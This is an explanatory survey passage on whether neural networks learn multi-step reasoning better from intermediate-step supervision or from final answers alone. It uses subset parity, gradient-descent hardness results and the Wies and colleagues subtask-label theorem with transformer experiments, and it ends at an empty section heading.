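# Learning multi-step reasoning from intermediate steps or from final answers alone

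## Kinds of supervision for multi-step problems

A solver works through a multi-step problem as a chain of simple steps, each easy once the earlier ones are right. Examples include long multiplication, mathematical proofs and most computer programs. A machine-learning system can learn to solve such problems from several kinds of supervision, meaning the information a teacher supplies during training. The teacher may write out the correct steps or grade the steps the system produces. Alternatively, the teacher may reveal only the correct final answer, or only whether the system's own answer was right.

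Information about steps takes more work to collect than information about answers. A short program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, but judging the reasoning has usually required a person who understands it. Human labellers graded about 800,000 individual steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company OpenAI. Whether a learner needs this information, and how much it helps, therefore matters in practice as well as in theory.

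### One problem under four signals

Theorists often study the question on a small artificial task called subset parity. In an 8-bit version, the learner sees a string of eight 0s and 1s and must say whether the number of 1s in four secret positions is odd or even. The positions stay the same from string to string, so a learner that sees enough strings might be able to work them out. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, use the general form, with *d* random bits and a hidden subset of *d*/2 of them.

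Let the hidden positions be 1, 4, 5 and 7, and let the string be 10110010. The hidden bits are then 1, 1, 0 and 1. Three of them are 1s, so the answer is "odd", written as 1. A solver who knows the positions can compute this in three steps. The first two hidden bits are equal, which gives 0 (even). The last two differ, which gives 1 (odd). These two results differ, which gives the answer, 1. Longer strings work the same way, with the results combined in pairs to form a tree.

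Two of the four signals are labels that the teacher writes. Answer-only labels pair the string with the final 1 and omit the intermediate results. Step labels include the correct intermediate results, so the learner receives the string followed by 0, 1 and 1. Step labels do not include the hidden positions, so the learner has to compare many strings to infer that the first 0 came from positions 1 and 4.

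The other two signals are rewards, which grade an attempt by the learner. Suppose the learner reads the string and writes 0, 0, 0. The first step is right, but the second is wrong and makes the final answer wrong. An outcome reward is a single grade for the whole attempt, given at the end, while step rewards grade each step separately.

| Signal | Steps in the data | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
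| Answer-only labels | none | the correct answer, 1 |
| Step labels | 0, 1 (correct, from the teacher) | the steps and the correct answer, 1 |
| Outcome reward | 0, 0, then the answer 0 (from the learner) | one grade: 0 |
| Step rewards | 0, 0, then the answer 0 (from the learner) | three grades: 1, 0, 0 |

The learner's third step combines two 0s correctly but builds on a mistake, so the last grade in the table follows a convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, marked every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues stopped grading at the first incorrect step. Under either convention, the only information the step grades for a failed attempt add to the outcome reward is the location of the first mistake.

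Step grades can also expose an attempt that succeeds by luck. If the learner had written 1, 0, 1, both intermediate results would be wrong, but the errors would cancel and the outcome reward would be a full 1.

"Supervising the steps" can mean providing step labels or step rewards, and researchers often don't say which. Step labels show the learner correct steps, including ones it could never have produced itself, while step rewards only grade steps that somebody took. The difference hardly matters in the parity example, because if a bit is marked wrong, the correct bit must be its opposite. But when a line of algebra is marked wrong, countless other lines could be right, and the learner can't find the right one from grades if no attempt contains it.

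"Learning from final answers alone" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to answer-only labels or to an outcome reward. The difference is easier to explain with terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the parity task, the state is the string together with the bits written so far, and the action is the next bit. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a full attempt, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, *H*, which is 3 here.

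Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the two kinds of reward data in these terms. With step rewards, one record of a three-step attempt is

(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, s₃, a₃, r₃),

where each s is a state, each a an action and each r the grade for that step. With an outcome reward, the record is

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, a₃, R), with R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃.

The learner still sees every state and action and lacks only the separate grades. With answer-only labels, it sees only the string and the final bit, not the chain of steps between them.

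The definition also makes the outcome reward the sum of the step rewards. A checker that looks only at the final answer fits this as a special case in which every step before the last earns 0. The grades in the table do not fit, because 1, 0 and 0 add up to 1 for an attempt that the checker scores 0. So two people discussing the same task can use the terms "step reward" and "outcome reward" to mean different quantities.

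### Measuring what a learner needs

Most of the theory of learning from labels starts from a setting that Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) describe in *CoT Information* for both shown and hidden chains. Inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the true rule, one of a known class of candidates, determines their labels. The learner guesses the rule from a sample of labelled inputs. Its error is the fraction of new inputs on which the guess gives the wrong final answer. Because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner, theorists ask for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε sets the accuracy and δ the confidence. Altabaa and colleagues measure the error on the final answer even when the learner has seen the whole chain in training.

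Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy and confidence. For a finite class, it grows at most with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, divided by the allowed error ε. Parity on 8 bits with four hidden positions has 70 candidates, one for each choice of positions. Any two candidates give different answers on exactly half of all 8-bit strings, so each random example with its correct answer has a one-half probability of ruling out any particular wrong candidate. After 13 examples, the chance that any of the 69 wrong candidates remains is below 1 percent.

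Counting candidates fails for infinite classes, such as all the functions a neural network can compute as its weights vary, so the VC dimension replaces the count. It is the largest number of inputs that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. If the hidden subset may have any size, the parities on 8 bits have VC dimension 8. Eight strings with a single 1 each, in eight different places, can receive any pattern of labels, because each pattern corresponds to one subset. Nine strings would have 512 possible patterns, but there are only 256 subsets.

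Sample complexity does not include the computing time needed to learn, which is measured by computational complexity. Computing time can be enormous even when the sample complexity is modest. With 256 bits and 128 hidden positions, there are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ candidates. By the same halving argument, about 260 examples are enough to identify the right one, but a learner that tested the candidates one by one would never finish. Computational complexity also depends on the method, since a cleverer procedure may avoid the search.

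Nearly all modern systems learn by gradient descent. Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the error in the network's outputs and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This leads to a good solution only if the small shifts point towards one. On the parity task with answer-only labels, the only error that can guide these shifts is the one on the final bit.

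A language model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or, here, a bit. Its chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate tokens before the final answer, which in the example is 0, 1. To use step labels, Wies and colleagues append the correct intermediate results to the input and train the network to predict them in order, followed by the answer. They use teacher forcing, which means that during training the network predicts each bit from the correct earlier bits, even where its own predictions were wrong. For the last step on the string above, it reads the correct 0 and 1. After training, it reads its own earlier output instead, so a mistake in the second bit carries over to the answer.

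### Origins of the question

Animal trainers used intermediate rewards long before computer scientists did. *Flexible shaping* (Krueger and Dayan, 2009) describes shaping as a method of instruction in which a teacher breaks a complete task into parts to make it easier to learn. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, when they taught a pigeon to bowl. For a magazine demonstration in 1952, Skinner had a Dalmatian running up a wall within twenty minutes by rewarding it for reaching a low stripe on the wall, then higher and higher ones. Of the four signals, this comes closest to step rewards, because the trainer rewards partial progress and cannot write out a correct jump for the dog to copy. The standard for earning a reward rises as the animal improves.

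Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, applied the idea to neural networks using an artificial task. Each image has 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contains three Tetris-like shapes, at random rotations and in one of two sizes. The learner must determine whether all three are the same shape, which requires recognising the shapes and then comparing them. The comparison resembles the exclusive-or operation from which parity is built. Gülçehre and Bengio tried support vector machines, decision trees, convolutional networks and other standard methods on up to 80,000 labelled images. Nearly all of them had close to 50 percent error on new images, about the same as guessing.

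They then built a network in two parts. The first part examines each of the 64 blocks of the image separately, and the second combines the results. In one version, they trained the first part on hints (step labels, in the terms used above) that gave the correct shape for every block or indicated that there was none. With 80,000 images, the network had a test error of 0.01 percent with hints and 12.4 percent without them. With 40,000 images, the error was 3.1 percent with hints and 36 percent without. A larger network without hints reached 6.7 percent after extensive tuning.

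Another trial helps explain the hints' effect. Gülçehre and Bengio gave the network hints for a single pass through 40,000 images, then trained it on final labels alone. It reached zero test error within 18 more passes, while the same network without that start did much worse. The architecture could therefore represent a good solution, and final labels were enough to reach it from a favourable starting point, but training got stuck when it started from random weights.

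Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, later solved the task completely from final labels, using a small generic network of five layers and training techniques that had since become common. They needed neither hints nor an architecture designed around the task. Even a reproduction of the original network made progress when trained for more than a thousand passes. They also proposed a harder matching task, on which several standard image networks again fell well short. A failed experiment shows only that certain methods failed with a certain amount of training, and it takes a proof to show that a problem is out of reach for a whole class of methods.

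The current terms come from work on language models. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished outcome-based approaches, which supervise the final result, from process-based approaches, which supervise each step of the reasoning. They used "process-based" for both training on human-written solutions (step labels) and training on human grades for the model's own steps (step rewards). Lightman and colleagues use "process supervision" more narrowly, for human grades that train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict such grades.

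Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker scores only the final answer. On the parity task, the checker would compare the third bit with the true parity and ignore the first two. Uesato and colleagues also tested an early relative of RLVR, in which the model writes many solutions to each problem, a program keeps those with the correct final answer, and the model trains on them. Early experiments did not settle whether the intermediate steps needed supervision too. Uesato and colleagues found that process supervision and final-answer supervision did about equally well on final answers to grade-school problems, while Lightman and colleagues found process supervision clearly better on harder problems.

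Two theoretical results seem hard to reconcile. Wies and colleagues prove that "unlearnable composite problems can become learnable" once the training data include the intermediate results. They show this first for subset parity, then extend it to every function computable in polynomial time. Jia and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning from outcome rewards is "no more statistically difficult" than from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the horizon. Their theorem assumes adequate coverage, meaning that the collected data represent well enough what other policies would do. They add that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the data. The first result suggests that step-level data can be indispensable, while the second suggests that much of the expense of collecting it may be unnecessary.

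## Why parities are hard to learn from the answer alone

A few dozen strings with their final answers are enough to identify a hidden parity on 32 bits, and a simple procedure can do it almost instantly. Gradient descent fails on the same task because it relies on averages over examples, and those averages hardly depend on which positions the parity includes.

### Finding the subset without a neural network

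Let the strings have 32 bits, 16 of them in the hidden subset. There are 601,080,390 ways to choose the subset. With ε and δ as before, the standard bound on the number of examples for a finite class of *N* candidates is

(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 10 percent error and 95 percent confidence, the bound is (20.2 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 230 examples. It applies to any class of this size, but parities need fewer. By the halving argument used earlier for 8 bits, 34 random examples rule out all the wrong candidates with 95 percent probability.

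The learner doesn't have to test the candidates one by one either. Give each position *i* an unknown sᵢ, equal to 1 if the position belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. Each example then supplies a linear equation: the unknowns at the positions where the string has a 1 must add up to the label, counting modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the strings have only three bits, and the learner sees 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. The equations are

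s₁ + s₂ = 1,
s₂ + s₃ = 1,
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the last cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the subset is positions 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations. For *n* bits, it needs *n* independent equations and roughly *n*³ operations. For 32 bits, 42 random examples include 32 independent equations more than 99.9% of the time.

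*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats parity as the standard example of a gap between algorithms that work on raw examples and algorithms that work on averages. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples exactly, while gradient descent, in its usual form, works on averages.

### What the gradient reveals about the target

The argument is easier if +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. A parity is then the product of the bits in its subset, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The correlation between two parities is the average of their product over all strings. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree on half the strings.

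Any two different parities are uncorrelated on uniformly random strings of ±1 bits, however much their subsets overlap. When the two parities are multiplied, each position in both subsets contributes the square of its bit, which is always 1. This leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one subset, and there is at least one such bit. Because the bits are independent and each averages zero, their product also averages zero. A guess with 15 of the 16 positions right therefore gives the correct answer on half of all strings, just like a guess with none right, so a learner that scores its guesses by their accuracy cannot tell that it is getting close.

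A neural network can compute many functions besides parities, so its gradient might pick up something subtler. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that it picks up almost nothing. Write p(x) for the network's output on the string x, h(x) for the target parity, and g(x) for the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight is

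average of p(x)·g(x) − average of h(x)·g(x).

The target appears only in the second average, which is the correlation between h and g. The candidate parities are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular axes in a space of functions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most the average of g². So g can correlate strongly with a few parities, but not with many. If the target is equally likely to be any of *N* parities, its expected squared correlation with g is at most the average of g² divided by *N*.

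Summing over all the weights gives the theorem that the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most *G*²/*N*, where *G*² bounds the average squared length of the vector of all these rates of change. For parities over arbitrary subsets of *n* bits, *N* is 2ⁿ. The result holds for any architecture and any fixed weights, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to common classification losses. The bound still limits a deeper or wider network unless *G* becomes enormous.

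On the 32-bit task, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than *G* divided by the square root of 601,080,390, or about *G*/24,500. A computer can represent a value that small, but a learner estimates its gradient from random examples, and the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number. To detect the target-dependent part, the learner would have to average over roughly as many examples as there are candidate subsets, which is hundreds of millions, even though 34 examples are enough to identify the right one. With 256 bits and 128 hidden positions, the target-dependent part is around 10⁻³⁸ times *G*, far below the rounding error of ordinary 16-digit arithmetic.

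Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network to compute the parity of a random subset of each string's bits. The network had one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input, and could provably represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings grew longer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than random guessing after a reasonable training time.

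Training can fail in the same way on far shorter parities when the network must also learn to recognise the bits. In another of their experiments, each input was a set of *k* small images of lines that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. A network trained only on that label succeeded with one or two images and failed completely with three, even after 20,000 training steps. When the training also included the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough. Measurements at the start of training traced the failure to sampling noise, which swamped the useful part of the gradient for the image-recognising layers when there were three or more images and only the final label.

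Gülçehre and Bengio blamed local minima for the similar failure on their shape-matching task. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse, although better settings exist elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed the difficulty to uninformative gradients instead, and more recent work supports the distinction. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a tree-shaped model that can represent the parity of all its input bits, and proves that no bad local minima prevent the model from learning it. A downhill path exists even from a half-learned state, but it is so flat that gradient descent may make hardly any progress.

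### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998) had found the same weakness long before, in a setting without neural networks. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, he looked for methods that still work when some labels are wrong. He reasoned that a method should be more robust if it relies on the overall statistics of a large sample rather than the peculiarities of single examples. In his statistical query model, the learner names a yes-or-no property of a labelled string and a tolerance τ, and receives the fraction of labelled strings that have the property, accurate to within τ. It never sees individual examples. An efficient learner may make only a polynomial number of queries, and τ may not be exponentially small.

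One such property is "the first bit equals the label". The true fraction is one half for every hidden subset except the one that contains position 1 alone, so the answer is nearly useless. Another is "the parity of positions 1, 4, 5 and 7 equals the label". This holds for all strings if those positions are the hidden subset and for half of them otherwise, so the query tests only one candidate. Kearns proved that cleverer queries can't do much better. For any property, the variance of the true fraction over a random choice of parity is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². Whoever answers the queries could therefore give the average over all parities every time and almost certainly stay within the tolerance for the actual target. After polynomially many such answers, many parities would still be possible.

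The proof does not rely on any unproven assumptions about computation. It also shows that a low VC dimension does not make a class easy to learn from averages. Parities have a VC dimension of order *n*, so a number of random examples proportional to *n* is enough to learn them, but the number of statistical queries needed grows exponentially with *n*.

Each component of a gradient is an average over examples, computed to limited precision, which makes it a kind of statistical query. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a formal proof that a statistical query algorithm can carry out gradient descent with approximate gradients. So if no statistical query algorithm can learn a problem, this form of gradient descent can't learn it either.

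### The price of a small subset

The difficulty depends on the number of candidate subsets, which is much smaller when only a few positions matter. Such a target is called a sparse parity. For a fixed number *k* of hidden positions, the number of subsets grows in proportion to *n*ᵏ. The last column of the table applies the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to three sizes of the task.

| Bits and hidden positions | Candidate subsets | Examples that identify the subset (95% confidence) | Typical effect of the target on the gradient, at most |
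|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 3 | 4,060 | 17 | *G*/64 |
| 32 and 16 | 601,080,390 | 34 | *G*/24,500 |
| 256 and 128 | 6 × 10⁷⁵ | 256 | about 10⁻³⁸ *G* |

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) describe the difficulty in terms of queries. A single query with tolerance τ can noticeably test only about 1/τ² possible parities. A learner that uses *T* queries therefore needs *T*/τ² to be at least on the order of *n*ᵏ, which is little better than trying every subset. Yet the number of examples needed to identify the subset grows only as *k* log *n*. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the query bound implies about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples. Researchers conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need a similar number of training steps, and have proved it under specific assumptions.

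Real networks come close to this limit on small tasks. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials. The error usually stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

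Barak and colleagues found that the network makes steady progress before the sudden drop, rather than searching blindly. Suppose a single artificial neuron switches on when at least half the bits are +1. The gradient on its *i*-th weight depends on the average of the label times bit *i*, taken over the strings that switch the neuron on. If position *i* is hidden, multiplying the label by bit *i* cancels that bit and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. Otherwise, it gives a product of *k* + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates slightly more with products of fewer bits, so the weights on the hidden positions get slightly larger gradients. About *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples are enough to detect the difference, and training then amplifies it. In a million random trials, no network finished early, as some would have by luck in a random search.

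A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning nothing. On longer strings, though, training time grew faster than expected from the small tasks, and for a subset of half the bits, even a training time of *n*ᵏ is infeasible.

### Ways round the theorem

The proofs apply when the target is chosen at random from a large class, the inputs are uniformly random, and the gradients are averaged over many examples with limited precision. Changing any of these conditions can make the problem easy.

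A learner that knows the subset in advance doesn't have to search for it. If the subset contains nearly all the bits, there are few candidates, and success can depend on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn these parities perfectly from random starting weights of +1 and −1, but that gradient descent with limited precision and a particular loss function fails from Gaussian (bell-curve) starting weights. If the subset both includes and leaves out a growing number of bits, no starting weights help when the batches are large and the precision is limited.

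The choice of inputs matters because parities are uncorrelated on uniformly random strings but can be correlated on others. Barak and colleagues point to work by Daniely and Malach, who trained networks on strings in which the hidden bits all had the same value. Such inputs reveal which bits belong together.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a negative result about learning parities with full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs. The proof adds random noise at every step, with a variance of at least 2⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰, so the noise can be exponentially small. For large enough *n*, a network of polynomial size that trains for fewer than 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps then does no better than chance, apart from an exponentially small margin, whatever its starting point. The same amount of noise in the labels would not stop Gaussian elimination from learning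 parities, so the failure comes from the training method.

They then prove that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each single example, can learn parities to near-perfect accuracy in polynomial time. The network must start from specially built weights, which do not depend on the hidden subset. The training steps then simulate an ordinary learning algorithm, using the weights as its memory. The same construction works for anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It relies on details in single examples that averaging over a batch destroys. The advantage disappears once the batches reach a large enough polynomial size.

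So neural networks can learn parities from final answers, at least when they start from a specially built network. But this isn't a practical method, since anyone able to build the starting network could run the imitated algorithm directly, as Abbe and Sandon more or less concede. They conjecture that a network fails if it starts from ordinary random weights and trains on one example at a time, but they prove this only when the starting weights and the gradients receive enough extra noise. The claim that usual training fails on large parities therefore rests partly on theorems about averaged gradients and partly on experiments.

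### Answers that contain traces of the steps

Parity is an extreme case because its answer is uncorrelated with every partial solution. Many multi-step functions are more forgiving. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three hidden bits among *n*, again written as +1 and −1:

- product: z₁z₂z₃
- staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The product is a sparse parity, and the staircase adds two simpler terms to it. A linear method, which fits weights to a fixed list of features, needs on the order of *n*³ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn the staircase, but not the product, from a number of examples proportional to *n*.

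The simpler terms let the network learn the bits one at a time. The staircase label averages +1 when z₁ is +1 and −1 when z₁ is −1, so the first gradients already distinguish z₁ from the rest of the *n* bits. Once the network's neurons respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ produces a gradient on the weights for z₂, which was absent before. Once they also respond to z₂, the last term does the same for z₃. With the product alone, the label averages zero for either value of any single bit, so weights that start near zero have no useful gradient to follow.

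Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general condition, the merged-staircase property. Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits. The function has the property if those products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has it, because the single-bit terms can introduce all four bits before the long product. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ introduces two new bits wherever it is placed. For their type of network and a number of examples proportional to *n*, the property is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning. The exceptions are special symmetric cases in which learning stalls.

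The learner here receives only one number per string, with no labels for the intermediate steps. It works out the easier parts first because the final answer correlates with them. Whether answer-only labels are enough for a multi-step problem therefore depends on how strongly the answer correlates with the intermediate results, not just on the number of steps.

### Functions that defeat every efficient learner

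Gaussian elimination solves the noiseless parity problem, but random errors in the labels make it doubtful that answer-only learning merely needs a better algorithm than gradient descent. Elimination adds equations together, so a few false ones soon corrupt the result. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000), gave an algorithm for noisy parities that takes slightly less than exponential time. For sparse noisy parities on *k* bits, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than *k*. Cryptographers have built several encryption schemes on the belief that no such algorithm exists.

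Cryptography also provides functions that are hard to learn even from noise-free examples. Anyone who holds the secret key to a pseudorandom function can compute it quickly. Without the key, its outputs look like coin flips, even to an observer who has seen many inputs with their outputs. A learner that predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance could distinguish the function from real coin flips. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can succeed on them, whatever its architecture or training method. Wies and colleagues use this older work to prove the negative half of their main theorem, that without step labels every polynomial-time learner has an error close to one half on some efficiently computable tasks.

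This result covers far more learners than the results on gradient descent, but it assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers keep testing the hardness assumptions behind particular schemes. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the most recent challenge, an AI-found quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, poses no immediate threat. If pseudorandom functions do exist, they are hard to learn because of what the learner gets to see. Computing one takes only a polynomial number of simple steps, and a teacher who holds the key could write out every step.

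## How subtask labels make parities learnable

A teacher who knows the hidden positions can write out the partial results behind every answer. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple neural network trained on these partial results can learn subset parity by gradient descent in polynomial time. The same network, trained in the same way on final answers alone, does no better than guessing.

### From a tree to a training sequence

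For 32-bit strings with 16 hidden positions, the teacher compares the hidden bits in pairs from left to right, as in the 8-bit example, and gets eight results. Comparing those in pairs gives four more, then two, then one, which is the answer. The 15 results form a binary tree, in which each node holds the parity of all the hidden bits below it.

A sequence model reads a line of tokens, so Wies and colleagues flatten the tree by writing it out row by row after the input, from the row of eight to the answer. A string of *d* bits has *d*/2 − 1 labels, including the answer, and the network reads 3*d*/2 − 2 tokens before it gives the answer. For 32 bits, that is 15 labels and 46 tokens.

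The loss is the average error of the network's next-token predictions at every position from the last input bit onwards. It excludes predictions of the input bits, which are random, so the network can't learn anything from predicting them. Teacher forcing gives the network the correct earlier labels during training, so it only has to compare the first two labels to predict the ninth, even if it would have got those two wrong itself.

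### Searching for pairs instead of subsets

The labels reduce the number of bit combinations to search. The first label depends on two of the 32 input bits, which can be chosen in 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 ways, while the 16 bits that determine the final answer can be chosen in 601,080,390 ways. By the halving argument used earlier, 14 random strings are enough to identify the first label's two bits with 95 percent probability.

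Later labels can depend on any two of the input bits and earlier labels, so the number of possible pairs rises slowly, reaching 1,035 for the last label. A learner that tried every pair for every label would test 11,255 pairs in all.

| Bits | Labels, with the answer | Pairs for the first label | Pairs for all labels together | Subsets for the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 28 | 109 | 70 |
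| 16 | 7 | 120 | 1,211 | 12,870 |
| 32 | 15 | 496 | 11,255 | 601,080,390 |
| 256 | 127 | 32,640 | 6,526,911 | 6 × 10⁷⁵ |

For 8-bit strings, the labels don't reduce the search, because there are more pairs to test than subsets. They help with longer strings, because the number of pairs grows polynomially with length while the number of subsets grows exponentially.

Fewer candidates also allow a stronger gradient. For 32 bits, the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limits the target's typical effect on the gradient to *G*/22 for the first label, compared with *G*/24,500 for the answer alone. Because these are only upper limits, they show that the old obstacle is gone but not that gradient descent will find the right pair.

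### The polynomial guarantee

To prove that training succeeds, Wies and colleagues analyse an Elman network, one of the oldest designs for reading sequences. It reads one token at a time and keeps a state, a list of *m* numbers. At each token, it updates the state by the rule

new state = ReLU(*W* × old state + *A* × token),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A weighted sum of the state gives the output, and the sign of the output is the predicted bit. Training changes only the matrix *W*, while the input and output weights keep their random starting values.

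The proof needs each label to be a simple function of a few earlier tokens. A comparison of two bits meets this condition, though no linear function will do. Let *s* be the number of 1s among the two bits, and write +1 for "equal" and −1 for "different", as before. The label has to be +1 when *s* is 0, −1 when *s* is 1 and +1 again when *s* is 2. A straight line cannot go down and come back up, but a parabola can:

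2(*s* − 1)² − 1.

So a two-bit parity is a polynomial of degree two with small coefficients. The paper's polynomial contains an arithmetic error, but the argument still holds because the polynomial given here is correct.

The rest of the argument comes from a theorem about recurrent networks. In *On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied targets that depend on *N* tokens of a long sequence. Earlier theory had covered only sums of functions of single tokens, and the sign of such a sum cannot show whether two bits differ. Wang and colleagues proved that a very wide network, trained by stochastic gradient descent from random weights, can learn functions that combine tokens. The number of samples and training steps it needs is exponential in *N* unless the tokens lie close together. If *N* is small, though, the number is nearly polynomial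 in the length of the sequence, even when the tokens are at opposite ends of it. That matters here because two neighbouring hidden bits may be far apart in the string.

Wies and colleagues apply this theorem to every labelled position at once. Their measure of complexity contains the factor

*T* to the power 16 + 3*N* + *q*,

where *T* is the number of tokens the network reads and *q* is the degree of the polynomial. With step labels, *N* and *q* are both 2, however long the string, so the power is 24. With the answer alone, *N* is *d*/2 and the measure grows exponentially.

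The argument so far assumes that the network reads correct earlier results. At test time it reads its own, so another lemma must connect the two cases. Suppose that under teacher forcing, where the network is given the correct earlier results, it gets every step right on some string. Then at test time it also writes the first result correctly, so its input for the second step is the same as under teacher forcing, and so on to the end. It can therefore fail only on strings where at least one teacher-forced step is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps.

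If each of the 15 steps on 32 bits has an error rate of 0.1 percent, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5 percent of the time. With the 127 steps for 256 bits, the same error rate gives a limit of 12.7 percent. To keep the limit the same for longer chains, the error rate per step only has to fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

Together these results give a polynomial bound on the size of the network, the number of examples and the number of updates. The bound is far too large to predict anything about real training. The main text of the paper gives the complexity of the parity steps as order *d*, but the explicit formula in its appendix gives *T*²⁴, and the number of updates grows with the square of that. For 32 bits, *T*⁴⁸ is about 10⁸⁰, far more than the number of subsets a brute-force search would test. Experiments are therefore needed to measure these requirements at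 a practical size, since the theorem only establishes how they grow.

The negative result comes from the gradient argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which applies to full gradient descent but not to training on single examples. Comparing it with a positive result for a different training method would prove little about the labels. Wies and colleagues therefore prove their positive result again for full gradient descent with limited precision, and check that their network's gradients are small enough for the negative theorem to apply. The two results then use the same network and training method and differ only in the labels.

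### Training with and without the labels

Wies and colleagues replaced the Elman network with a transformer, the architecture of current language models. They trained a standard 12-layer model the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. They repeated each task with three random seeds for the data and tried several learning rates and other settings. The table gives the average number of training steps, each on a batch of 32 strings, before accuracy on held-out strings passed 60 percent. A dash means that they report no results with step labels for that size.

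| Bits | With step labels | With answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 10 | – | 843 |
| 12 | – | 4,049 |
| 14 | – | 31,160 |
| 16 | 333 | 211,660 |
| 18 | – | 1.5 million |
| 32 | 1,480 | no learning in over 2 million |
| 64 | 11,000 | no learning in 100,000 |
| 128 | 58,330 | no learning in 100,000 |
| 256 | 720,160 | no learning in 100,000 |

The exact threshold of 60 percent hardly matters, because accuracy stayed near 50 percent for most of the training and then jumped, passing 95 percent very soon after it first rose above chance. Barak and colleagues saw the same kind of jump on sparse parities.

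At 32 bits, the model with step labels needed about 47,000 of the more than four billion possible strings. It must have learned the rule, since it had seen almost none of the strings it was tested on. At 18 bits, the model without step labels processed about 49 million strings in training, although only 262,144 different ones exist.

The failure at 32 bits is weak evidence by itself, because the model trained for two million steps, barely more than it needed for 18 bits. The growth in training time at smaller sizes is stronger evidence. Without step labels, every two additional bits from 12 bits upwards multiplied the training time by about seven, while the number of candidate subsets rose less than fourfold. If that growth continued, 32 bits would take about a trillion steps. With step labels, going from 8 to 256 bits multiplied the training time by about 9,000. Training time therefore grew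 roughly as *d* to the power 2.6, and a polynomial fits this growth much better than an exponential.

Even with subtask labels, long strings took many training steps to learn. After 100,000 steps, the model trained on 256-bit strings still did no better than chance, and a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the labels did not help.

### An earlier case for decomposition

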